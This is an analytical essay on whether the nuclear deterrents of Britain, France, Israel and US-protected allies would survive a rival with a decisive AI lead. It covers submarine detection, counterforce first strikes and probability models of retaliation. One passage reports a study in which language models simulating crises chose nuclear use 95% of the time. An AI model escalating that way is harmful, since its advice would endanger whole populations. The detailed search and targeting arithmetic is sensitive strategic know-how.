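# Middle-power deterrence against a state with a decisive AI advantage

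## Nuclear deterrence, middle powers and what a decisive AI lead would threaten

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states own nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia hold about five-sixths of the warheads available for use. Britain, France and Israel each hold fewer than 300. Other countries, including South Korea and Japan, own none and depend on an American promise to retaliate on their behalf. All five of these countries are middle powers in AI, meaning they have military or economic weight but do not lead in building the most capable systems. If another state pulled far enough ahead in AI to find hidden weapons, shoot down missiles or block launch orders, the threats that protect these countries might stop working.

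### How the threat of punishment works

A government contemplating an attack compares what it would gain with what it would lose. Deterrence by punishment raises the expected losses by threatening damage so great that no gain could justify it. The UK government's August 2026 booklet *The UK's nuclear deterrent* gives this reason for keeping the British nuclear force. Deterrence by denial lowers the expected gains by making the attack likely to fail, as a strong army or good air defences may do. Nuclear weapons suit punishment because a few can do so much damage. One British warhead has a yield of about 100 kilotons, more than six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

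The threat of nuclear retaliation deters little if an enemy can destroy the weapons before their owner uses them. Suppose a state keeps all its warheads at two airfields known to its enemy. The enemy can bomb both and escape retaliation, so it has a reason to strike first. The owner, knowing this, has a reason to fire early in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describe the same pressure on states that keep missiles in fixed silos. One incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, which tempts leaders to launch before they lose them.

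States escape this trap by acquiring a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called this capability the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where she appeared with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As long as both sides have it, striking first is suicidal. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

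A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. It is much harder than attacking cities, which are large and do not move, because the attacker has to know where the weapons are, hit them accurately, and have enough warheads to cover them all at nearly the same moment. The reward for success is also much greater. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful counterforce first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours, because the victim would then be at the mercy of the attacker's remaining weapons.

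Small nuclear powers cannot disarm Russia, which has roughly 4,400 usable warheads, so they threaten the damage that a few dozen warheads can do. This policy, called minimum deterrence, means keeping only enough weapons to inflict damage that no opponent would accept. The UK government promises to maintain no more destructive power than a credible deterrent needs, and the House of Commons Library calls France's equivalent policy "strict sufficiency". Minimum deterrence is cheap, but it works only if those few dozen warheads survive, receive their orders and reach their targets.

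An opponent must also believe that the threatened state would retaliate. Retaliating against another nuclear power invites further destruction at home, so whether the threat is believable depends heavily on what is at stake. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about the outcome to risk Russian missiles. In their view, the threat becomes believable when an enemy invades the nuclear state itself. Winter-Levy, following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, describes contests between nuclear states as a balance of nerves more than a balance of power. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited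 leverage over matters that Russia considers vital.

A small nuclear state will usually care more about its own survival than a stronger enemy cares about conquering it, which helps it deter an attack. But its determination won't deter an enemy that can stop its retaliation.

### The British, French and Israeli forces

Except for the French patrol record, the numbers below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Britain, France and Israel now all keep their totals secret. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would add warheads and stop disclosing how many it has.

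| | Britain | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile, January 2026 | About 225, of which 120 operationally available | About 290, of which 280 deployed | About 90 |
| Submarines | 4 nuclear-powered, 3 of them operational | 4 nuclear-powered, 3 of them operational | 5 diesel-electric boats that may carry nuclear missiles |
| Missiles | 48 Trident II D5 ballistic missiles on submarines | 48 M51 ballistic missiles on submarines; cruise missiles for aircraft | About 50 Jericho ballistic missiles on land; perhaps 20 cruise missiles on submarines |
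| Nuclear-capable aircraft | None | About 50 Rafales | About 50 F-15s and F-16s |
| Patrol practice | One submarine always at sea, with about 40 warheads | At least one submarine at sea; three sailed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine | No confirmed nuclear patrols; warheads probably stored apart from their launchers |

The three arsenals together come to about 605 warheads, slightly fewer than China's 620. Some sources put the French total at 370 instead of 290. *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) also reports the higher figure, which includes about 80 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The last detailed official account of the French force dates from February 2015, when President François Hollande said that France had 300 warheads, 48 submarine missiles and 54 cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation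 Profile*. The estimate of 290 will become outdated as France builds more warheads, and outsiders will have less information to correct it.

Deterrence depends less on the size of the stockpile than on how much of it would survive an attack. Britain's submarines share one base, at a known location on the Clyde in Scotland. A surprise attack on the base would leave Britain with the single boat on patrol and its 40 or so warheads. A French submarine carries about 80, if the 240 warheads for submarine missiles are spread evenly over the three operational boats. With warning, both countries can protect more warheads by sending more boats to sea, as France did in 2022. Israel is harder to judge because it has three kinds of delivery system but may keep its warheads in storage. If it does, it needs either time to bring them out or storage sites that an enemy cannot find or break open.

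Britain now finds it hard to keep even one nuclear-armed submarine at sea. Refits have overrun, and the replacement submarines, originally due in 2028, are now due in the early 2030s. According to Kristensen and Korda, patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s but have reportedly lasted 150 to 200 days in recent years.

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, nevertheless thinks that concern about numbers goes too far. In *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent*, Freedman (2025) judges that either the French or the British force could survive a first strike and do massive damage to Russia. That is a fair assessment of the present, which he explicitly says is what he means. It depends on Russia being unable to find a submerged French or British submarine reliably enough to count on destroying it, so it does not carry over to an opponent that could do so.

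### Allies that depend on an American promise

Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's threat to retaliate on behalf of an ally. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 33 states without nuclear weapons that base their defence on another state's. Belarus relies on Russia, and the other 32 rely on the United States. Most of the 32 are European members of NATO, and the four outside Europe are Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

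The American nuclear guarantee is tangible in Europe, where the United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at airbases under American custody, and several allies train to deliver them with their own aircraft. Japan and South Korea host no such weapons. Their protection depends on American forces stationed elsewhere and on the belief in Beijing, Pyongyang and Moscow that an American president would use them. Allies have doubted the American promise since it was first made. French policy, as Freedman recounts it, began from the view that no state could be expected to risk national suicide for another, and Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Other allies accepted the doubt, partly because their own bomb would have cost too much and partly because they did not expect the United States to have to keep its promise.

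### What would make an AI lead decisive

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI large enough that its holder could impose its will on other states and keep that position. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure or with a new generation of drones. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise their nuclear deterrents by making the oceans transparent to expose submarines, locating every mobile launcher or building impenetrable missile defences.

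Which of these would be decisive depends on the victim. If France's survival were at stake, only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against it. South Korea has no warheads, so subnuclear dominance would be enough unless the United States intervened. Even a nuclear state has many interests it would never fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib expect an AI superpower to win proxy wars with impunity while its rivals' arsenals remain intact. They think those rivals could still defend their own territory but would lose most of their influence beyond it.

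The case for taking a strategic monopoly seriously rests on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a way to accelerate every kind of military research at once. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of undersea sensing. If AI made it advance ten times faster by 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress. When the last of America's planned new missile submarines made its first patrol, detection would already be fifty years ahead of what designers might have expected at the end of its life. Submarines serve for decades, and Britain now expects its present boats to last 37 or 38 years, so the same mismatch would threaten the next British submarines, due in the early 2030s, and the French ones, due in the mid-2030s.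 Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold figure as an illustration and make no forecast, and the national security officials they interviewed were deeply uncertain about all of this.

Goldstein and Salib are warier. They grant that the most common error about AI is to underrate it, but think the next most common is to imagine systems that can do anything. Nuclear warheads are simple devices by modern standards, and no amount of intelligence changes how poorly sound and radio waves carry information through seawater.

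In late 2026 the United States leads in AI, but neither it nor China is close to a strategic monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. A gap of months would matter far more if AI systems began to improve their successors quickly enough for the leader to pull far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to threaten sabotage before that happens.

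A middle power faces different problems depending on whether the AI leader is its rival or its ally. If China overtook the United States in AI, Britain and France would have to ask whether their own missiles could still get through to Chinese targets. Japan and South Korea, which rely on the United States to retaliate on their behalf, would have to ask the same about American missiles.

An American lead, which is more likely at present, would not give these countries a new enemy. It might even make the American guarantee more believable, since a president who could prevent Russian or Chinese retaliation would no longer be risking American cities to defend Seoul or Warsaw. But the United States would need its allies less and could demand more of them, and they would have little left to bargain with. Britain's position is especially awkward because it draws its Trident missiles from a pool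 shared with the US Navy.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Lalwani lists three ways a state could undermine an opponent's second strike: destroying the weapons, blocking the orders to launch them, and intercepting them after launch.

Strategists call an attack that destroys a whole nuclear arsenal at once a splendid first strike. The attacker would have to know the position of every weapon, including those at sea. Winter-Levy doubts that AI will make this possible soon, largely because the attacker must find every submarine at the same time, and a single survivor may carry as many as 200 warheads. This argument is stronger for the United States than for Britain, which normally has one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads. Finding that submarine would still be very hard, but easier than finding all of America's, and an attacker who succeeded would then have to destroy only the base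 on the Clyde.

Blocking the launch means disabling nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications a government uses to decide on and order a launch. This is easier when one person holds the authority to launch. Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British weapons, and only the president can authorise the use of French ones. Goldstein and Salib identify the same weakness in the American system, where killing the president might delay retaliation until the chain of command became clear. They add that the weapons themselves are not networked and cannot be hacked directly, so the systems that transmit the orders are the more plausible target. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* quotes the government's 2021 defence review, in which the submarine on patrol is "at several days' notice to fire".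 That notice period suits a force built to retaliate, but it also gives an attacker days to interfere.

Missile defence helps the AI leader more against a small nuclear force than a large one. A system that would make little difference against Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads might stop most of an attack with 40. This is partly why France has kept upgrading its M51 missile, and each version is thought to be better than the last at getting past defences.

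The AI leader would not have to perfect any of these methods, because partial successes compound. Its defences would face only the warheads that had survived the first strike and received their orders. But an attacker needs great confidence before it acts, so a defender can deter it by creating enough doubt. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Defenders can add to the doubt with decoys, jamming and faked submarine noise. These countermeasures take time to build, and both Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a very rapid jump in AI could leave an opponent without any.

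The weaker side also faces uncertainty. A British or French government that suspected an AI leader of tracking its submarine could not easily check. It might back down in a crisis because of a capability that the leader did not have, or did not trust enough to use.

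## How much retaliation is enough: minimum and proportional deterrence

If an AI leader found ways to block part of a small nuclear state's retaliation, that state could no longer be nearly certain of hitting back. Whether the remaining chance would deter an attack depends on how large it is, how much damage retaliation would do, and what the leader stood to gain by attacking. British and French governments argued for decades about how much damage they needed to threaten. They worried less about the odds of being able to retaliate, because they mostly expected a submerged submarine to survive.

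### What Britain counted as enough

Peter Blaker, a defence minister, told Parliament in 1982 that a deterrent must threaten so much damage that nothing an aggressor hoped to win would seem worth it (Hansard, *Independent nuclear strategic deterrent*). He said it must also pose that threat continuously, even under surprise attack.

The definition doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable, and British officials never agreed on a figure. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) traces their arguments through declassified files. Ainslie campaigned against nuclear weapons, but the study consists largely of the officials' own words.

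| Year | Who proposed it | Damage thought sufficient to deter the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | British Nuclear Deterrent Study Group | 40 cities, hit by 44 one-megaton weapons, with 38 million dead |
| 1962 | Joint Intelligence Committee | 20 cities, or perhaps only the five largest |
| 1971 | Hermann Bondi, chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence | Riga or Odessa, if Britain were defending only itself |
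| 1978 | A group of officials under Sir Antony Duff | Any one of these: command centres in and around Moscow; Moscow, Leningrad and two more cities; ten cities without Moscow; 30 targets with one warhead each |
| 1978 | David Owen, Foreign Secretary | One million deaths anywhere in the country |

Officials considered a city destroyed if it would stop functioning. In the early 1970s they assumed this would happen if half its buildings were severely damaged, and by 1978 they had lowered the threshold to 40%. At that level of damage they expected at least 40% of the inhabitants to die outright.

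The chair of the 1959 study group thought its figure of 40 cities was arbitrary and suggested ten. The Treasury liked low numbers because they were cheaper, and ministers settled on 15. Michael Quinlan, the defence official who drafted much of Britain's later nuclear policy, wrote that in the early years planners usually worked out what the force they had or intended to buy could do, and then asked whether that was enough. Ainslie thinks they continued to work this way. So the "minimum" has never been the result of a calculation, and it can go up. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* dropped a plan to cut the stockpile ceiling to 180 warheads and set it at 260, about 45% higher, citing new technological and doctrinal threats. King's College London's *The UK nuclear warhead stockpile* observes that this increase raised the question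 of what a minimum deterrent is.

Owen and Quinlan had the sharpest disagreement. Owen doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for the limited gain from attacking Britain alone. Quinlan answered that a million deaths was about a tenth of what deterrence required, given that the Soviet Union had lost 20 million civilians in the Second World War. He also doubted, as the Mail & Guardian reported from the files, that an enemy would believe Britain would choose incineration over subjugation to inflict so modest a strike. Prime Minister James Callaghan and his senior ministers sided partly with Owen. They found all the Duff group's options too demanding and thought that threatening fewer than ten cities, excluding Moscow, might be enough.

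Another of the British standards would not apply against a state with a decisive AI advantage. The intelligence committee's five-city figure, which officials later called the Moscow criterion, assumed that such losses would leave the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. The Duff group used the same test in 1978 and added China. A state with a decisive AI advantage has, by definition, no rival strong enough to exploit its losses. Britain would have to rely on the Duff group's other test, whether the damage would outweigh the benefit of removing Britain from the international scene or seizing its resources.

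### What France counted as enough

Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, argued in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960) that a nuclear force need only be proportional to the value of what it protects. Conquering France would be worth much less to the Soviet Union than eliminating the United States, so France could deter it with far fewer weapons than the Americans needed, provided that Soviet losses would exceed what France was worth. Gallois called this proportional deterrence, and French officials still speak of deterrence of the strong by the weak. President Charles de Gaulle reportedly said that France would soon be able to kill 80 million Russians, and that nobody lightly attacks such a country, even if they could kill 800 million French people, supposing there were that many.

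Later French presidents moved away from measuring retaliation by the number of people it would kill. In a 2008 speech at Cherbourg, Nicolas Sarkozy said an attacker would suffer damage out of proportion to its objectives, and that its centres of political, economic and military power would be the first targets. Emmanuel Macron used similar language in 2020, and neither gave a number. British policy has moved in the same direction. The 1980 paper explaining the purchase of Trident referred to threatening key aspects of Soviet state power.

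Gallois's argument has always had critics, partly because it applies to any country that can build a bomb. Sokolski (2004), in *Getting MAD*, objects that if a modest, secure arsenal aimed at cities can deter a great power, more governments will want one.

A decisive AI lead creates a different problem for proportional deterrence. Gallois assumed that the attacker's prize was France. An AI leader trying to impose its will on the whole world might care little about French territory but a great deal about removing one of the last arsenals that could resist it. The prize would then be permanent dominance, and the damage needed to outweigh it could be far greater than Gallois had in mind. If the leader only wanted to win a trade dispute, the prize would be much smaller, but few would believe a nuclear threat over trade.

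### The odds that a warhead arrives

So far the argument has taken it for granted that the threatened damage would actually happen. For a country with one submarine at sea, the chance that at least one warhead reaches its target is

P = s × c × (1 − k^W)

where s is the chance that the submarine survives, c the chance that its launch order arrives, k the chance that defences stop any one warhead, and W the number of warheads it fires. The term k^W is the chance that the defences stop every warhead, so 1 − k^W is the chance that they miss at least one. The formula assumes that interceptions are independent, meaning that stopping one warhead makes it neither more nor less likely that the defences will stop the next.

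The numbers below are illustrative, with c fixed at 0.9. The last column shows how large a loss the attacker would have to consider the damage, as a multiple of the prize's value, before the attack stopped being worthwhile. This is for an attacker that simply weighs average losses against gains and expects the victim to try to retaliate.

| Case | s | k | W | P | Damage needed, as a multiple of the prize |
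|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine safe, good defences | 0.95 | 0.90 | 40 | 84% | 1.2 |
| Submarine safe, excellent defences | 0.95 | 0.99 | 40 | 28% | 3.5 |
| Same, with more warheads | 0.95 | 0.99 | 96 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Submarine probably found, good defences | 0.05 | 0.90 | 40 | 4% | 23 |

A British submarine carries about forty warheads, and 96 is a load of twelve missiles with eight warheads each. Defences that stop nine warheads in ten hardly protect the attacker, because on average four of the forty still get through. Defences that stop 99 in 100 protect it far better, though more warheads can offset some of that protection. More warheads do not help if the submarine has been sunk. With s at 0.05, P cannot exceed 4.5%, however many warheads the submarine carries. The increase in Britain's stockpile ceiling therefore helps against missile defence but does almost nothing against detection,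 unless the extra warheads go to sea in another submarine.

British officials made estimates of the same kind during the Cold War. According to Ainslie, a 1967 study gave two submarines a 96% chance of hitting 20 out of 30 Soviet cities if there were no effective missile defences. In 1973 officials put the chance of twelve warheads getting through Moscow's defences at 45% to 88%, depending on the assumptions. The range was wide even though it concerned a single defensive system that American intelligence had been watching for years. An estimate of what a future AI leader could intercept would be much less certain.

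Real interceptions would not be independent either. A decoy that fools the defences once will probably fool them repeatedly, so warheads would tend to get through together or not at all. A defence that works perfectly 99 times in 100 and fails completely the other time still stops 99% of warheads on average, but with the submarine safe, P drops from 28% to just under 1%. When the defence fails, all forty warheads arrive. For a given average interception rate, the formula therefore makes retaliation look more likely and less severe than it would be.

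### Would a 4% risk still deter?

An attacker would probably put the risk below 4%, because the formula leaves out the chance that the victim decides not to fire. The Ministry of Defence's 1980 paper on Trident, *The Future United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force*, rejected a force that was unlikely to hit important targets, partly because Soviet leaders might infer that a country with only a modest chance of doing intolerable damage had only a modest chance of finding the resolve to try. If the state leading in AI thought a British prime minister was as likely to hold back as to fire, its estimate would fall from 4% to 2%.

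When the stakes are small, P hardly matters. Britain had plenty of nuclear weapons and Argentina had none when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, but a British nuclear strike over the islands was never a believable threat, and even a P of 84% would not have made it one.

A state that already dominates the world economy has little need to launch an unprovoked invasion of Britain or France, and doing so would mean accepting a chance of about one in 23 of losing at least one city, and more likely several. Governments don't usually judge the risk of losing a city by the average number of deaths, even though a 4% chance of a million deaths averages out at 40,000, fewer than the 58,000 Americans who died in the Vietnam War. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its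 leaders did not think the public would accept it. In his view, what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question that technology can't answer. American planners have long thought it worthwhile to reduce losses from twenty cities to two, while many academics think either loss would be a disaster that should rule out the attack.

The calculation changes in a crisis. In peacetime an attacker compares a 4% risk from striking with no risk from waiting. If it believes that the middle power is about to fire, it compares the 4% with the much higher risk of waiting and losing track of the submarine, and striking first begins to look safer. Leaders have also knowingly run much larger risks. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war over its missiles in Cuba at between one in three and even.

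AI might also make a state care less about damage from retaliation. A comment on the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state could disperse its AI infrastructure and restore lost systems from backups after a war. The essay's author replies that a democratic American government would still want to be nearly certain of escaping retaliation, but an authoritarian one would have fewer qualms. The author adds that any government would have less practical need to protect its workers once machines run the economy.

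A 4% risk would therefore probably deter a democratic AI leader from starting a war with a country that was not threatening it. It would be a poor deterrent in a war that had already begun, or against a ruler who thought permanent dominance was achievable.

### Crises as auctions

The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even very advanced AI is unlikely to weaken a nuclear state this much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the larger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it can always raise the stakes, even when it is losing. A crisis between nuclear states is therefore more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear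 war, or even by using nuclear weapons in a limited way, and a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more.

North Korea is the main example. It has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. But in Fearon's view, its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and America's vast superiority has given the United States no noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un stop building them. Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. If that is right, an AI-driven economic boom would not by itself let the leading AI state conquer a nuclear state, because the extra wealth wouldn't reduce the damage it would suffer from retaliation.

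A contest of resolve requires both sides to be able to create risk. P is the greatest risk that a middle power can create by threatening to fire everything it has. When P is 84%, a desperate British government can raise the danger beyond what almost any attacker would tolerate. When P is 4%, the AI leader can accept the greatest risk Britain is able to create, so the strength of British feeling about independence no longer settles the outcome. Stronger resolve then helps Britain only if the leader's own interest is not worth running a 4% risk.

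So Fearon's conclusion depends on the claim that an attacker could never be confident that P had fallen so far. Fearon claims this for states with well-postured forces, and allows that AI might help a leader seize marginal territory even from a nuclear state.

### A strike that nobody can test

A disarming first strike would be a single, unprecedented event, and the attacker couldn't practise it on the real targets. An air traffic system is also very complex, but engineers can correct it after small failures. Fearon can't see how AI could reliably estimate the probability of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to work together for the first time. AI could run better simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about a secretive enemy, and nobody would have data to show whether the new forecasts were more accurate or badly misleading.

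Cyberattacks have the same weakness. Winter-Levy notes that an attacker can't test its malware on the enemy's real launch network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker has to test it on a model of the network instead, and that model can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one.

This argument deters only a leader that understands it, and an AI leader might not. Its systems would have a long record of being right about things it could check, such as weapons designs, drone battles and the movements of conventional forces, and its generals might come to trust them about a first strike, which they could not check. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, argues more generally that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever it can really do. Fearon in effect replies that few leaders would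 gamble on a first strike whatever their AI systems predicted, and he sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first.

Simulations might make such a crisis worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models simulating international crises used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. No government has used them since 1945. A leading state that relied on models like these to predict how Britain or France would behave could wrongly conclude that they were about to fire. If it then struck and its simulation had missed a submarine, it would discover the surviving missiles too late to help either side, as Fearon's argument implies.

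A middle power could try to weaken the leader's confidence in its submarine tracking beforehand, for instance by surfacing a submarine somewhere unexpected. But it would not know where the leader's system had estimated the submarine to be, so it could not tell whether surfacing had exposed an error or confirmed the estimate.

The argument is also weaker for small forces than for large ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that every step in a strike works 99.9% of the time and that all of them must work. A strike with 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 50 steps succeeds 95% of the time. Attacking Russia is closer to the first case, while attacking Britain on an ordinary day, with one submarine at sea and the rest at a known base on the Clyde, is closer to the second. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues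 that the United States probably could not disarm China, but that small nuclear powers would probably be much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

An attacker could also rehearse the most difficult part, which is tracking the British submarine. If it believed that it could follow the boat, it could do so for several patrols without attacking and check each track against the time and place of the boat's return. It would still not know whether the submarine would behave differently in a crisis or use decoys held in reserve. Nor could it rehearse sinking the boat and destroying the base, but torpedoes and missiles are familiar weapons that navies fire in trials. The attacker would face far fewer uncertain steps than the thousands on which Fearon's argument relies.

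An attacker would have to get more steps right against France, which has aircraft as well as submarines. In 1979, when Britain was planning to buy Trident, its military chiefs recommended five submarines instead of four, which would have allowed two to be at sea, partly because the Soviet Union might learn to sink one. The Treasury thought such a breakthrough too unlikely to justify the cost. A Treasury official, John Hampford, wrote that "the bigger the force, the larger the white elephant", and Britain eventually built four. A second submarine on patrol would raise P in the bottom row of the table from about 4% to about 9%, if each boat's chance of survival were independent of the other's. That might well not be the case, since a method that found one would probably find the other.

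## Finding and destroying a small nuclear force

To disarm Britain, an attacker would have to sink the submarine on patrol and destroy the base on the Clyde. Against France, it would also have to destroy the few air bases that house the nuclear-capable Rafales. The bases are easier targets than the submarine because they don't move. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave very little time to get a boat out of port or an aircraft off the ground.

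Israel's warheads are probably in storage in peacetime, so their safety depends on the attacker not knowing where they are. In a crisis Israel could load warheads onto its submarines and scatter its aircraft and its Jericho missiles, which outside analysts think travel on trucks. The attacker would then have to run several searches at once.

Israel's truck-mounted launchers would be the easiest to find. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a state could already build enough radar satellites to follow trucks across an entire country, and Israel is only about the size of Wales. But the countermeasures are cheap. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, opaque fabric blocks cameras, and decoy launchers add false targets. Pimpale thinks a defender could do all this within months.

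The largest nuclear powers have far more redundancy. The United States has silos, bombers and, according to the Hoover Institution, fourteen ballistic missile submarines. An attacker with a 90% chance of tracking and sinking any one submarine would have that chance against the single British boat at sea. If eight American boats were at sea and the attempts were independent, its chance of sinking all eight would be only 43%.

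Allies make up for some of the weakness of a small nuclear force. An attacker that disarmed Britain might still face French and American retaliation, so it might have to disarm several countries at once. A country with a small force is most exposed when its allies would not retaliate on its behalf, or when the AI leader is the United States.

### Why the attacker needs a fresh position

In *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) points out that sinking a submarine is not especially difficult once an attacker knows where it is. An attack submarine trailing it closely could use torpedoes. An attacker farther away could use a nuclear depth charge. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton charge could destroy a modern missile submarine within 3.6 kilometres.

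Each charge would cover about 41 square kilometres. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 9 kilometres of its last known position after an hour, and the attacker would need at least seven charges to cover that circle. After a day the circle would have grown to 155,000 square kilometres, and covering it would take nearly 3,800 charges. The attacker therefore needs a position that is at most an hour or two old when it strikes, and a single sighting earlier in the patrol won't help.

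### Sonar

The table gives ranges for each way of detecting a submerged submarine. The passive sonar figures come from Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study of the American, Russian and Chinese fleets. The rest come from Pimpale, Coy and CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection*.

| Method | Claimed or estimated range | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar on the seabed | 5–63 km for a slow submarine, 50–90 km for a fast one | Background noise; quiet submarines |
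| Passive sonar towed by a ship | 1–6 km for a slow submarine, 3–49 km for a fast one | As above |
| Low-frequency active sonar | Roughly 50–100 km | Reveals the searcher |
| Satellite radar | Detects wakes at the surface | Weak against deep, slow submarines; blocked by sea ice |
| Satellite lidar | Depths to about 200 m, perhaps 500 m in future | Cloud, sea ice |
| Magnetic sensors | 1.2 km claimed today, about 10 km at most in the near term | Signal fades with the cube of distance |

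Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. The figures above are Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. British and French submarines are probably quieter, so detection ranges against them may be shorter. In 2009 the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and its French counterpart Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as a sign of how hard it is for one submarine to detect another.

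Take the best case for a towed array against a slow boat, a range of 6 kilometres on either side. A ship travelling at 10 knots would sweep about 5,300 square kilometres a day and need five years to cover ten million, roughly a quarter of the North Atlantic. A hundred such ships would need 19 days. Even then they could miss the submarine, because it might move into water they had already searched. The chance of finding it by time t is

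P(found) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time one complete sweep would take. By this formula a search needs about three times T to reach 95% and more than four times T to reach 99%, and it never reaches certainty. Britain's longer patrols give a searcher more time before a fresh boat takes over. If T were 200 days, a 65-day patrol would end with a 28% chance that the searcher had found the boat, and a 175-day patrol with a 58% chance. On the other hand, longer patrols mean fewer departures from port, when a submarine is easiest to pick up.

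AI could help find submarines by extracting fainter signals from the noise. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains and no serious threat to missile submarines for decades. Warming water is also making submarines harder to find by shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas that *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) covers.

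In the 1980s, however, American attack submarines were much quieter than Soviet missile submarines and followed them on patrol. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. But the episode shows that a more advanced rival can track a nuclear power's missile submarines.

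Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine, so it has time to turn away. It can also wear a coating that absorbs sound, or emit sound that partly cancels the echo. A searcher can make avoidance harder by placing silent, hidden receivers away from the transmitter. Such networks are easiest to build close to home. China's Transparent Ocean Initiative, for example, is a monitoring network in the South China Sea. A British submarine would not need to go there to strike Beijing, which is about 8,000 kilometres from Scotland, because Trident missiles have a maximum range of about 12,000 kilometres. If China were the AI leader, it would have to search the Atlantic, far from its own bases. The United States already has listening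 arrays there.

### Satellites and magnetic sensors

Satellites can search the whole ocean without first knowing roughly where a submarine is. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and under some conditions they can detect the slight wake that a moving submarine leaves at the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new radar constellation in 2028, and Pimpale thinks that either it or China could have continuous coverage by 2030. Even with continuous coverage, the satellites would still have to detect a wake. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably find missile submarines on their normal patrols, when they move slowly at great depth in the open ocean.

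Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses and can detect a submarine that isn't moving. A boat can escape it by staying under cloud, though an attacker could wait for clear weather to strike, or by diving below 200 metres if future lidar cannot reach deeper. But very-low-frequency radio, the usual way of sending orders to submarines, reaches only a few tens of metres into seawater, so a boat that deep would have to come up or trail an antenna near the surface to receive them.

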